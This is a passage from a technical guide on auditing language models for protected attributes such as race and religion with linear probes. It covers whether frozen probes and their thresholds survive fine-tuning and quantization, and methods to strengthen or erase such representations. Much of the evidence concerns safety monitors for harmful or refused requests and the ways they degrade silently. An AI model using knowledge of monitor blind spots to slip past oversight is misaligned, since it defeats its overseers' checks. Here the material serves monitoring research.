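The failure of both probes does not prove that the model has stopped representing the attribute. Reusing the same texts keeps the sample size and the share of marked texts constant, so a large fall in AUC probably comes from a change in the model. But if the old probe scored barely above the threshold, a small loss or chance variation can push the new result below it, and the right report is still "underpowered".

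The attribute may also survive elsewhere in the network. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) studied activations from models that summarise health records. Adversarial training made patients' recorded gender harder to recover from the last token, but it was still almost perfectly recoverable from a representation pooled over tokens. Before reporting that the representation was lost, the auditor should test other layers and tokens, and try a nonlinear probe.

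### What a rotation does

In the simplest case, each group's activations form a round cloud, with the same spread in every direction, and the centres of the two clouds are s standard deviations apart. A probe along the line between the centres has an AUC of Φ(s/√2), as before. If fine-tuning turns that line by an angle θ, the frozen probe still measures along the old line, where the centres are now only s cos θ apart:

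AUC = Φ(s cos θ / √2)

For s = 4, the frozen probe's AUC is 0.998 before any turn. A 30° turn lowers it only to 0.993. A 60° turn halves the separation and lowers the AUC to 0.92, and a 90° turn lowers it to 0.5. The refitted probe measures along the new line, so its AUC is 0.998 at every angle. At 90°, the frozen probe's score is the same as if the attribute had vanished, and only the refitted probe can detect that the attribute is still represented.

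Real clouds aren't round, so the same turn can lower the frozen probe's AUC far more. Suppose the groups differ by 4 along an activation's first entry, where the variance is 1, and not at all along the second, where the variance is 9. Fine-tuning then turns the whole space by 30°, so the frozen probe picks up 0.866 of the original first entry and 0.5 of the second. The gap shrinks to 4 × 0.866 = 3.46, while the variance grows to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. The separation is 3.46/√3 = 2, and the AUC is 0.92, as low as after a 60° turn of round clouds. A turn into directions where texts hardly vary lowers the AUC less than the formula predicts.

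Actual model updates can rotate a representation substantially with little effect on a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies four base models, which have learned only to continue text, and two successors of each, the developer's chat version and a distilled version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. The probes detect requests that a model should refuse. They were trained on XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", so that a probe can't rely on the words alone.

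The mean-difference direction turned by 30–35° in the distilled models and 17–34° in the chat models. For a probe with an AUC of 0.90, the formula predicts that a 30° turn lowers the AUC by about 0.03. The frozen probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts. One reason for the difference is that the successors separated the two kinds of request slightly better than the base models did, as the refitted probes showed in all eight cases. Another is that the frozen probes on the distilled models kept 88–98% of the available separation, compared with the 82–86% predicted from the angles, which suggests that part of the turn was into directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

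Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts. The rotation therefore seems to be a general effect of the update rather than specific to harmful requests, which makes the result more useful for other attributes.

Refitted probes often improve after the model is trained further. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes for truth made fewer errors on the later versions of OLMo-3, an open model, than on its base version, regardless of the number of training labels. A frozen probe's AUC can therefore stay the same even when the model has come to represent the distinction more clearly.

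### Compression and fine-tuning

The largest test of frozen probes is less reassuring. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and kept them frozen through twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. The other seven used LoRA, which makes fine-tuning less resource-intensive by leaving the original weights fixed and training small low-rank changes to add to them. These changes can stay separate or be merged into the weights. QLoRA trains them on top of a quantized model.

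The four probes were for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. The design had 2,880 cells, one for each combination of 2 models, 4 probes, 12 updates, 6 layers and 5 random seeds. Only 2,520 were completed, because Gemma lacked public versions for three of the quantization methods.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
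|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to leave the model's outputs unchanged, and this seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too. Merging made no difference, so the damage comes from the weight changes, not from how the vendor serves them.

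The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight trained sets of LoRA changes, four for each model, so the evidence is narrower than the number of cells makes it look. Duan repeated one fine-tune with three random seeds, and the median AUC change varied by at most 0.024. The contrast with quantization is large enough to hold despite the small number of fine-tunes, but the exact percentages could differ a lot with other training data.

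The type of probe mattered as much as the type of update. The personal-information probe lost at least 0.05 of AUC in 57% of its cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. Part of this spread comes from the AUC scale, because an AUC near 1 changes little when the separation shrinks, and the refusal probe started at a median of 0.993, compared with 0.848 for the personal-information probe. Converting the median AUCs into separations with s = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC) removes this effect. The personal-information probe was still the most fragile on this measure, with a typical loss of about 31% of its separation, compared with about 8–12% for the others.

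This probe is the closest of the four to a probe for a protected attribute, because it has to detect concrete details, as a race probe does with names. Duan suggests that such details lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning shifts more easily, and that training the model to remove personal information degraded the probe further. The second explanation can't be the main one, because in a follow-up experiment with three of the updates, the probe lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC under each, including updates that trained refusal and safety.

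Refitting the probe shows that the information was mostly still there. In 42 cells that Duan checked, a new probe recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. This result matches the "fails, works" row of the table above, so most of these representations had moved.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Duan's refusal probe, the most stable of the four, used the same XSTest prompts as Tsatsos. An auditor who tested only that probe would have concluded that frozen probes survive fine-tuning, so testing a probe for one attribute doesn't show whether a probe for another will survive.

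### The same features in different contexts

Fine-tuning can leave a direction unchanged but change which texts activate it. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The autoencoders still reconstructed the activations well, with unexplained variance only about 2–3% higher than on the base models. But on the roughly 13–17% of tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed most, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active.

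One study tested whether a representation survives fine-tuning by looking at refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For both the base and chat versions of the model, it listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists. Ablating a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while ablating one built from the base model's list left about 70% safe. The test covers one behaviour in one small model, and the direction built from the chat model's list matched the known refusal direction only loosely, with a cosine similarity of 0.51.

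A religion feature that responded to "I am a Muslim" before fine-tuning might also start to respond to surnames afterward. A frozen probe tested only on explicit statements would keep its AUC, even though the model now infers religion from much weaker evidence. The auditor should therefore compare the frozen and refitted probes separately for each kind of marker, and include the near misses recommended in an earlier section.

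Probes are still needed after fine-tuning even when the old and new activations are very similar, because the strengths of the features in them can differ much more. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares activations from Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning on four separate tasks. The old and new activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but when they went through a sparse autoencoder, the similarity of the feature strengths fell as low as 0.557.

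Even a cosine of 0.96 means that an activation has moved by √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or 28% of its length, if that length is unchanged. In the mortgage experiment described earlier, changing the applicant's name moved activations by about 1% of their length. Those are different models, but the comparison shows that an update could displace the whole signal from a name with little effect on overall similarity.

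More sensitive measures can instead raise alarms when accuracy has barely changed. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, compared ways of detecting drift without labels. Among LoRA-style changes that reduced accuracy by less than one point, Procrustes distance raised an alarm in 38.7% of cases, and Raju's own measure did so in 6.5%. An auditor can use such an alarm to decide when to run the probe test, but not to identify which attribute's representation changed.

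### When the order survives and the threshold fails

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which is enough for deciding whether an attribute is decodable but not for acting on individual cases. For example, an employer might use a probe to send an application for human review whenever the model seems to have detected the applicant's religion. The threshold might be set for a false-positive rate of 1%, so that the probe flags 1% of the applications containing no sign of religion.

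If the scores of those neutral applications follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Suppose an update raises every score by one standard deviation. The ranking doesn't change, so neither does the AUC, but the threshold is now 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and 9.2% of neutral applications exceed it. A downward shift of the same size cuts the false-positive rate to 0.04%. If the two groups' mean scores are four standard deviations apart, the downward shift also cuts the share of religious applications that the probe catches from 95% to 75%.

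Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this in ordinary public releases. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the next version of the model. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates, testing two of the updates on a second dataset. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

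The rate rose most in Mistral-7B, from 1.01% in the base version to 15.12% in the chat version. The AUC fell by only 0.0058, and no other comparison showed a larger change. The rate fell in only one comparison, between two chat versions of Mistral. There, the share of harmful prompts detected dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973. All 18 comparisons would have met Duan's criteria, which use only AUC.

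In the first of the study's two phases, where every update started from a base model, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second, where all but one of the updates started from an already fine-tuned model, the rate at least doubled in two of nine. Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the type of update, because the two phases also used different prompt formats. They describe an anonymous submission, *The Base Case* (2026), which tracked thresholds through the training stages of two other models. It too found that rankings held while thresholds drifted, and that updates moved thresholds more in a base model than in one that had already had further training.

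The content of the fine-tuning data seems to matter as well. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on general instructions and on two sets of safety data, using the same number of examples each time. The safety data moved the false-positive rate 5 to 7 times as far from its target as the general instructions did, on a logarithmic scale. It also caused a larger average change in the activations, which pointed more towards the probe's "harmful" side. The damage was greatest after just 25 steps, and more training did not increase it. Each version came from a single training run. One of the safety datasets contained some of the test prompts, but the other, which did not, showed the same pattern.

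### Checking and resetting the threshold

The mean and spread of the neutral scores explain most of these changes. If the updated model gives neutral texts a mean score of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the expected false-positive rate at an old threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

Suppose T is 2.33, the old mean was 0 and the old standard deviation was 1. Raising the mean to 0.5 increases the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%. If the standard deviation also grows to 1.3, the rate reaches 8%. Shire and Kim predicted the change in the rate by applying the observed changes in mean and spread to the old scores. In 90.5% of 63 later cases, the prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. Using only the change in the mean, 73.0% were that close. Both figures overstate the method's accuracy because most rates hardly moved. Among the 22 cases where the rate changed appreciably, the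 figures were 77% and 41%.

The auditor can also use the formula to check an updated model without new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through each updated model and estimated the new rate from their mean and standard deviation. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this method detected 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and raised false alarms in about 10% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria detected 2% of the same cases.

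The auditor can easily correct the false-positive rate by scoring the stored neutral texts with the frozen probe on the new model, then moving the threshold to the score that 1% of them reach. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-positive rate was between 0.98% and 1.02%. The true detection rate did not always recover. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, it was 35.1% after the reset, down from 39.6% before the update.

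The true rate after a single reset can also differ from those averages. With 1,000 neutral texts, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 texts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

The stored texts must resemble the ones the probe will be used on. Shire and Kim report that in *The Base Case*, resetting the threshold restored the rate only when the harmless inputs came from the same population as the original ones. An employer therefore shouldn't use neutral texts about software jobs to reset a threshold for nursing applications.

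Setting the threshold from unlabeled live applications is riskier. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among all incoming prompts. It worked when 1% of the prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the share rose to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target and the probe missed most harmful prompts. The share of applicants who mention religion can also change, for instance when an employer starts advertising through a church.

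### Realigning the activations

If a representation has only moved, the auditor can also leave the probe alone and move the activations back. Realignment takes a set of unlabelled texts and collects activations from both models, h(x) from the old one and h′(x) from the new one. It then finds a matrix A that minimises

Σ ‖A h′(x) − h(x)‖²

and applies the frozen probe to A h′(x). In the rotation example, A would be the opposite rotation, and the AUC would return to 0.998. The method needs activations from the old model, which a vendor may withdraw, so an auditor has to collect them before the update.

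Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that had degraded enough to need it. A cell counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but the results were much better than it required. The personal-information probe returned to a median AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Realignment made performance worse when the matrix was random or the pairs of activations were shuffled, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same text. Leask and Al Moubayed used a different method and reached a compatible conclusion, that simple transformations of the representation partly explain why some old probes do poorly on fine-tuned models.

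Realignment is less reliable for thresholds. Shire and Kim tried ridge regression, which allows any matrix but penalises large entries, and an orthogonal Procrustes map, which allows only rotations and reflections. With the ridge map, the false-positive rate was wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests (nine on each of the two groups of public updates and nine on their own fine-tunes). With the Procrustes map, it was wrong by that much in 13. Ranking was fine in every case, but it had also been fine without realignment.

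The fitting minimises the average error over whole activations, while the false-positive rate depends on a few extreme scores along a single direction. A matrix for activations with 4,096 entries has nearly 17 million numbers, and these experiments fitted it to 1,000 texts. The ridge penalty limits overfitting by pulling the matrix's predictions towards the average. If that pulls every score 20% of the way towards the neutral mean, the scores keep the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But a neutral text must now start 2.33/0.8 = 2.91 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 2.33, to cross the threshold, so the false-positive rate drops from 1% to 0.18%.

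A Procrustes map can't shrink activations in this way, but it also can't undo any stretching caused by the update. In Shire and Kim's results, the leftover errors in mean and spread accounted for the false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 in every Procrustes test. They did so in only 56–63% of the ridge-map tests on public updates, so the ridge map had apparently distorted the extremes of the distribution as well. The auditor still has to reset the threshold after realigning.

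### Coordinates that don't depend on the axes

Another approach avoids the old axes altogether. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by its angles to a few hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. If h(a) is the activation for anchor a, the matching coordinate of text x is

arccos( h(x)·h(a) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a)‖) )

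Rotating all activations together or rescaling them by the same factor leaves these angles unchanged, but adding a constant to every activation changes the angles. In the main version of the method, h(x) joins the activations from all layers, so the auditor doesn't need to choose a layer.

Probes on these coordinates worked about as well as ordinary probes on the model they were trained on, and they lost less performance than ordinary probes when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusal data with LoRA and QLoRA. They also transferred to unrelated models, keeping on average at least 85% of their AUC's margin over chance, while ordinary probes moved between Llama and Mistral models of the same size did no better than guessing.

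The failures show that frozen probes can fail when transferred to another model, and that using relative coordinates does not remove the need to refit them. A probe that predicted whether a maths solution would be correct had an AUC of only 0.52 when transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79.

The choice of probe can also matter. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that mean-shift probes, which have no settings to tune, transferred between models at least as well as logistic regression. An auditor who expects the model to be updated could freeze a mean-shift probe alongside a more accurate probe.

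### Use can change while decodability stays put

Everything above concerns whether an attribute is still decodable, but its status is stable only if the model also uses or ignores it as it did before. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether models could recall obligations stated earlier in a prompt. During 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, one model's recall fell from 59% to 51%, while probes refitted to decode the same information showed no trend in accuracy. The model increasingly failed to act on information that seems to have remained readable. This was a single training run, and the absence of a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant.

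Fine-tuning could also make a hiring model start using a racial signal that it previously represented but did not use. The auditor therefore has to repeat the causal tests on the new version. For ablation and steering, the direction has to be estimated again from the new activations, because a null result with the old direction might only mean that the representation has moved. Patching whole activations between the members of a counterfactual pair needs no direction, which makes it a good first test after an update.

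### What carries over to protected attributes

Most of this evidence comes from safety probes, and none of the frozen probes above detected race, sex, age or religion. Work on protected attributes has covered parts of the question. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models to predict people's occupations from their biographies, and probed every layer for gender before and after. It also gave the same training to randomly initialized networks, which controls for gender information that comes from the occupation task itself. Because this design trains new probes each time, it can measure how much gender information remains, but not whether a probe trained before fine-tuning would still find it.

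*Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared the outputs of base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning reduced gender bias somewhat but left its pattern almost unchanged, with a correlation above 0.98. This suggests that the associations behind the outputs survive ordinary instruction tuning, but it doesn't show where in the model they are. Further training can still change how a model uses a protected attribute. In the two versions of the Perspective toxicity model described earlier, training aimed at bias clearly changed how the predictions responded to mentions of LGBTIQ+ people.

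In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that probes trained on base models often worked on the instruction-tuned versions, and that the attributes easiest to decode were the ones that persisted. If this also holds for people's characteristics, representations of explicit gender markers should survive fine-tuning better than those of faint cues to religion or class.

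A rotation or a shift affects a linear probe in the same way whatever the probe detects, so the geometry applies fully to probes for protected attributes. Their thresholds also need to be checked separately from AUC. It is reasonable to expect fine-tuning to disturb a race probe more than quantization does, because Tsatsos's unrelated control directions turned about as far as the safety direction.

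The failure rates of Duan's four probes differed sevenfold under the same updates, so the rate for a refusal probe can't be used to predict the rate for a religion probe. It is also unknown whether fine-tuning on hiring data would be especially disruptive, though the effect of safety data on safety probes is a reason to test it. Some training may weaken the representation itself, as alignment training seems to do for race, and realigning the probe can't recover a distinction that the model no longer represents.

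## Strengthening a distinction the model fails to draw

Alignment further trains a base model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. The main evidence that it can weaken a model's representation of race comes from *Aligned but Blind*, which compares base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3. The study also tests a correction that adds race to the model's activations instead of removing it.

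### Less explicit bias, more implicit bias

The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds. An explicit prompt asks how much the model agrees with a stereotype, such as that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". An implicit prompt lists the two objects and tells the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. Other prompts replace the objects with pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or with words for guilt and innocence. The explicit score is the share of answers that endorse the stereotype, so it should be close to 0%. The implicit score is the share of answers that pair "black" with the negative word, so random assignment would score 50%.

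In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment cut explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.13% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%. The aligned model's implicit bias was almost the same, at 93.6%, when the prompt included an instruction to consider black and white purely as colours, but it fell to 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two words. The aligned model seems to treat the bare words as colours, so its training against racial stereotypes has no effect.

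To check this inside the network, the researchers used a form of patching on the 8-billion-parameter version. They asked the model whether "something" refers to race or color, and replaced the activation for "something" with the activation for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt. In the introduction, they report that aligned models are 52.2% less likely to interpret the ambiguous words as race, but they don't show how they calculated this number. The detailed results use another score, the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over layers. A positive score means a reading closer to color.

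| Where the patched activation came from | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" alone | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names associated with each race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The contrast is clear within the aligned model, where the bare words behave like colours and the names don't. The comparison with the base model is weaker. The base model's score for names is almost the same as its score for words described as colours, so the test may not work well on a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions. In a second test, which used the 70B models to describe their own activations, the aligned model produced 74.4% fewer race-related descriptions than the base model on implicit prompts.

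### Adding race in the early layers

For the first correction, the researchers ran the aligned 8B model on "Race: black and white" and saved the activations for the last two colour words. They then used these to replace the original activations in the implicit prompts, ten consecutive layers at a time. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing activations in early layers worked best, and replacements that started after layer 18 had little or no effect, perhaps because the words' meaning was already determined by then.

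Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on 431 examples, each of which follows an ambiguous sentence about black and white with a statement about race. They also tested the adapters on explicit prompts and on race questions from BBQ, a benchmark designed to elicit stereotyped answers.

| Layers fine-tuned | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Biased answers on BBQ | No clear answer |
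|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| 1–20 | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| 21–32 | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| All | Unstable | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

The low explicit bias after fine-tuning all the layers is less impressive than it looks, because a response that never commits to an answer can't endorse a stereotype. The early-layer version is the better candidate.

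It is less certain that reading "black" as race caused the improvement. One of the training answers says that White and Black employees often experience workplace ethics policies differently because of corporate bias. Examples like this may teach a model to talk about discrimination as well as to read "black" as race. Fine-tuning another copy on statements about sex discrimination that don't mention black or white would help separate the two effects.

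### Is a model that misses race therefore biased?

According to the paper, aligned models have safeguards against racial stereotypes that work only when the model represents race. The 8B results fit this explanation poorly. Explicit prompts moved the aligned model's reading of "black" and "white" away from colour, from 0.188 to 0.005, yet 61.1% of its explicit answers were biased. In the 70B model, alignment reduced race-related descriptions by 60% on explicit prompts too, but explicit bias still fell sharply. Representing race may help a safeguard, but it isn't enough, and a model can become less biased while representing race less.

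The word-association test also depends heavily on ambiguity. A model that treats "black" as a colour might pair it with "revolver" because many guns are black. The paper counts this as bias because a reader could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for a public chatbot, but the result then reflects word meaning as much as attitudes to people. When the test used names, the aligned 70B model gave the negative word to the Black name less than half the time. Screening a résumé with the name Lakisha Baker on it is closer to the test with names.

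Ambiguity can't explain every gap between explicit and implicit tests, though. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) describes two earlier studies that covered four kinds of bias and found such gaps, and the double meaning of "black" is relevant to at most one of those kinds. It says one of the studies showed that alignment suppresses overt stereotyping but leaves the underlying associations intact, which would produce the same gap without any blindness to race. Newer models may also behave differently, since many reason before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such reasoning can lower implicit bias.

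An auditor who finds that a model doesn't represent race can't infer bias from that alone. That inference holds only if the input is about race, a stereotype can still affect the output, and a safeguard depends on recognising race. In a hiring decision where race must not matter, it would usually be desirable for the model not to represent it.

### When the right answer differs by group

The case for adding a distinction is stronger when the correct answer depends on it. Difference awareness is the ability to recognise differences between groups where they matter. Wang and colleagues give the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men but not to women. A model that says the draft applies equally to both is factually wrong, even if its answer sounds fair.

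Common debiasing instructions can make such mistakes more likely. Wang and colleagues tested four of these instructions, including requests for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes, on three large models, and DiffAware scores fell in nearly every test. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to answering that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged the models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, because the models also singled out groups where they shouldn't. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware, so general progress may not solve the problem.

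These scores depend on how the researcher asks the question. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models the same questions in 22 formats, which differed only in how they presented the answer choices and whether the answer came before the reasoning. For the median combination of model and question set, format explained 90% of the variance in DiffAware. Each combination fixed the model and the questions, so the rest of the variance came from randomness between runs. The 90% therefore doesn't show that format matters more than the choice of model, but the ranking of models did change with the format. Anyone testing a correction should use the same several formats before and after applying it.

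### Neurons for difference and for equality

Zhang and colleagues suspect that models default to equal treatment. They base this on substitution, the psychological term for answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Here, the hard question is whether a group difference matters in the situation and what follows from it, and the easy answer is to treat everyone the same, which is called formal equality.

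To test this, they had the model first label the situation as one for equal treatment or for recognising a difference, and then answer. To find the relevant neurons, they kept the question fixed and inserted either the correct label or the wrong one. In each layer, they selected the 100 neurons whose activity increased most under each label. They then switched these neurons off in seven models while the models answered questions about which groups need more help to enter an occupation.

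| Neurons switched off | Questions tested | Relative drop in score | Drop in percentage points | Drop with random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference awareness | Groups need different answers | 17.11% | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| Formal equality | Groups need the same answer | 34.89% | 20.4 | 0.4 |

The random control makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the drops. However, Zhang and colleagues selected the neurons separately for each question, by their response to an inserted label, and measured each drop from the model's performance with the correct label. The drops are good evidence that these neurons carry the label's influence to the answer, but weaker evidence that the model relies on them when no label is supplied.

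To test the claim about defaults, Zhang and colleagues measured both sets of neurons under an ordinary prompt. The equality neurons were the more active set in over 70% of scenarios in six of the seven models, but in only about 35% (707 of 2,000) in Gemma-2-9B. The equality sets also contained 11% fewer distinct neurons on average, and those neurons were more often active together. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a simpler rule that is easier to default to.

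The models' answers don't always fit that account. On the occupation questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna got 76.8% of the "different" cases right with an ordinary prompt, but only about 44% of the "same" cases, so its main fault was singling out groups too often. The two-step prompt raised accuracy on the "different" cases to 89.7% but lowered it on the "same" cases to about 14%, because the model labelled 96.7% of all the questions as being about difference. When the researchers supplied the correct labels, accuracy was 91.6% on the "different" cases and about 80% on the "same" cases. This model could use the distinction when given the label but was bad at identifying when a difference mattered, so making it more sensitive to differences in general would be the wrong correction.

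Engineers can also amplify neurons instead of switching them off. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) used 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, to look for neurons that help a model recognise bias. Amplifying these neurons gave the best average rank among eight debiasing methods on three small models, and worked much better than amplifying the same number of random neurons. This is only indirect support for strengthening over removal, because the neurons encode knowledge about bias rather than a person's race or sex.

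Some of the improvement is also debatable. In one example, amplification raised the probability of the continuation "He was looking for a car to steal" from 11% to 50%. The paper presents this as debiasing because the model had strongly preferred a kinder continuation and now gave both the same probability.

### Training a layer to predict the attribute

If the representation itself is weak, an engineer with access to the weights can add a second goal to training. A linear classifier takes the activation h at a chosen layer and calculates p, the probability that the attribute is present, for example that "black" refers to race in this sentence. Training then minimises

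L = L_task − λ[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where L_task is the loss on the model's main job, y is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if not, and λ sets the importance of the second goal. The added term is the one that trains a logistic-regression probe, but here it also adjusts the network weights that produce h.

If w is the classifier's weight vector, the added loss pushes h by an amount proportional to λ(y − p)w. When "black" refers to race (y = 1), the push is proportional to 0.7λw at p = 0.3 but only 0.05λw at p = 0.95, so training concentrates on the texts where the model still fails to draw the distinction.

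The training data must include non-racial uses of "black", such as "black coat", labelled y = 0, or the layer may learn to treat every "black" as racial. The 431 examples in *Aligned but Blind* all led to statements about race, and the fine-tuned model then brought up racial considerations in plain word-sorting tasks. Bringing up race would be a new error when a user was asking about colours.

This method suits a general-purpose model that has to apply many rules, provided the engineer has labelled texts. If it succeeds, the attribute is decodable at that layer, but the engineer still has to run the causal tests described earlier to learn whether the model uses the attribute.

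A further loss can control how the attribute relates to the decision. Tucker and Shah (2022), in *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness*, gave the protected attribute and the decision separate subspaces and penalised the average squared cosine between their directions, which is zero when the subspaces are perpendicular. They tested this on German credit data, with being over 25 as the protected attribute. Moving an activation to change the predicted age group then had no measurable effect on the credit prediction. The ratio of the change in the credit prediction to the change in the age prediction was 0.00, compared with 0.13 in a network that lacked both this penalty and a second one that shaped the distribution of activations.

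But a linear classifier trained on these activations predicted age group with 81% accuracy, no better than the study's guessing baseline. The network may have had little information about age to use.

### Routing decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a list of named concepts the only route to the decision. The first part of the network predicts the concepts from the input x, and the second part sees nothing except those predictions:

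ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the decisions. For the clothing shop that bans headwear, the concepts could be "wears a head covering", "wears it for religious reasons" and "an exception would cause the shop undue hardship". Suppose the model rejects an applicant who wears a hijab, and its score for the second concept is 0.1. A reviewer can set that score to 1 and run the second part again. If the decision changes, the model had failed to recognise the religious practice. If it doesn't, the error is in how the model combines the concepts.

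Bottlenecks work best for narrow decisions with a short list of legal conditions, especially when someone has to review individual cases. They are a poor fit for a general chatbot, because nobody can list every concept it will need, and a missing concept can reduce accuracy. A concept's score can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest. If the second part receives graded scores instead of yes-or-no values, small differences in the score for "head covering" could convey the applicant's sex.

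Neither method is needed when the model already represents the distinction but fails to apply it. Stating the rule in an instruction takes less work, and for GPT-5.6-Luna, supplying the correct label was enough to fix most of the errors.

### Does a clearer representation invite misuse?

A model that recognises religion more reliably is also more useful to an employer who wants to reject Muslims. That employer could train a probe on the strengthened layer and use it to sort applicants. In the mortgage experiments described earlier, a small amount of fine-tuning turned a racial signal into biased decisions.

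Strengthening a distinction can cause unintended harm. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge whether a question calls for recognising group differences and to explain its answer. The original model answered yes for 88.6% of the questions, although the correct answer was yes for only 50.2%. Training raised accuracy from 39% to about 68%, but it also made 435 of 1,624 explanations more harmful. In their illustration, the trained model correctly answers that a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, then adds that Catholics have superior moral understanding.

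A second round of training, on safer explanations, cut the number of such cases to 119. The cases used for this training came from the same test questions, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller. There is some evidence that the improvement carries over, since on 280 separate open-ended questions the final model handled harmful premises well 90.0% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the original.

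Keeping the representation weak would protect few people from deliberate misuse. Models already recognise names and explicit statements about religion, and an employer can read those without a model. Recognising that a sentence is about race also helps a model to refuse a discriminatory request.

This reply is much less convincing for faint cues. Training a model to infer religion from writing style would give employers information they might not otherwise have. A rule on religious accommodation rarely requires such inferences, because applicants can say what they need. Engineers should therefore strengthen the distinction only for explicit statements, unless the rule they are implementing requires more. They should also rerun the counterfactual pairs for every decision in which the attribute must not matter, since the new signal may now affect those decisions too.

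## Removing the attribute's influence on decisions

The simplest way to keep a model from basing decisions on race or sex is to instruct it to ignore them. Instructions can fail, as a hiring experiment described below shows, so researchers have also developed methods that edit the model's activations. Most of these methods attempt erasure, which means transforming the activations so that a given class of classifiers can no longer predict the attribute from them.

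### Deleting one probe's direction after another

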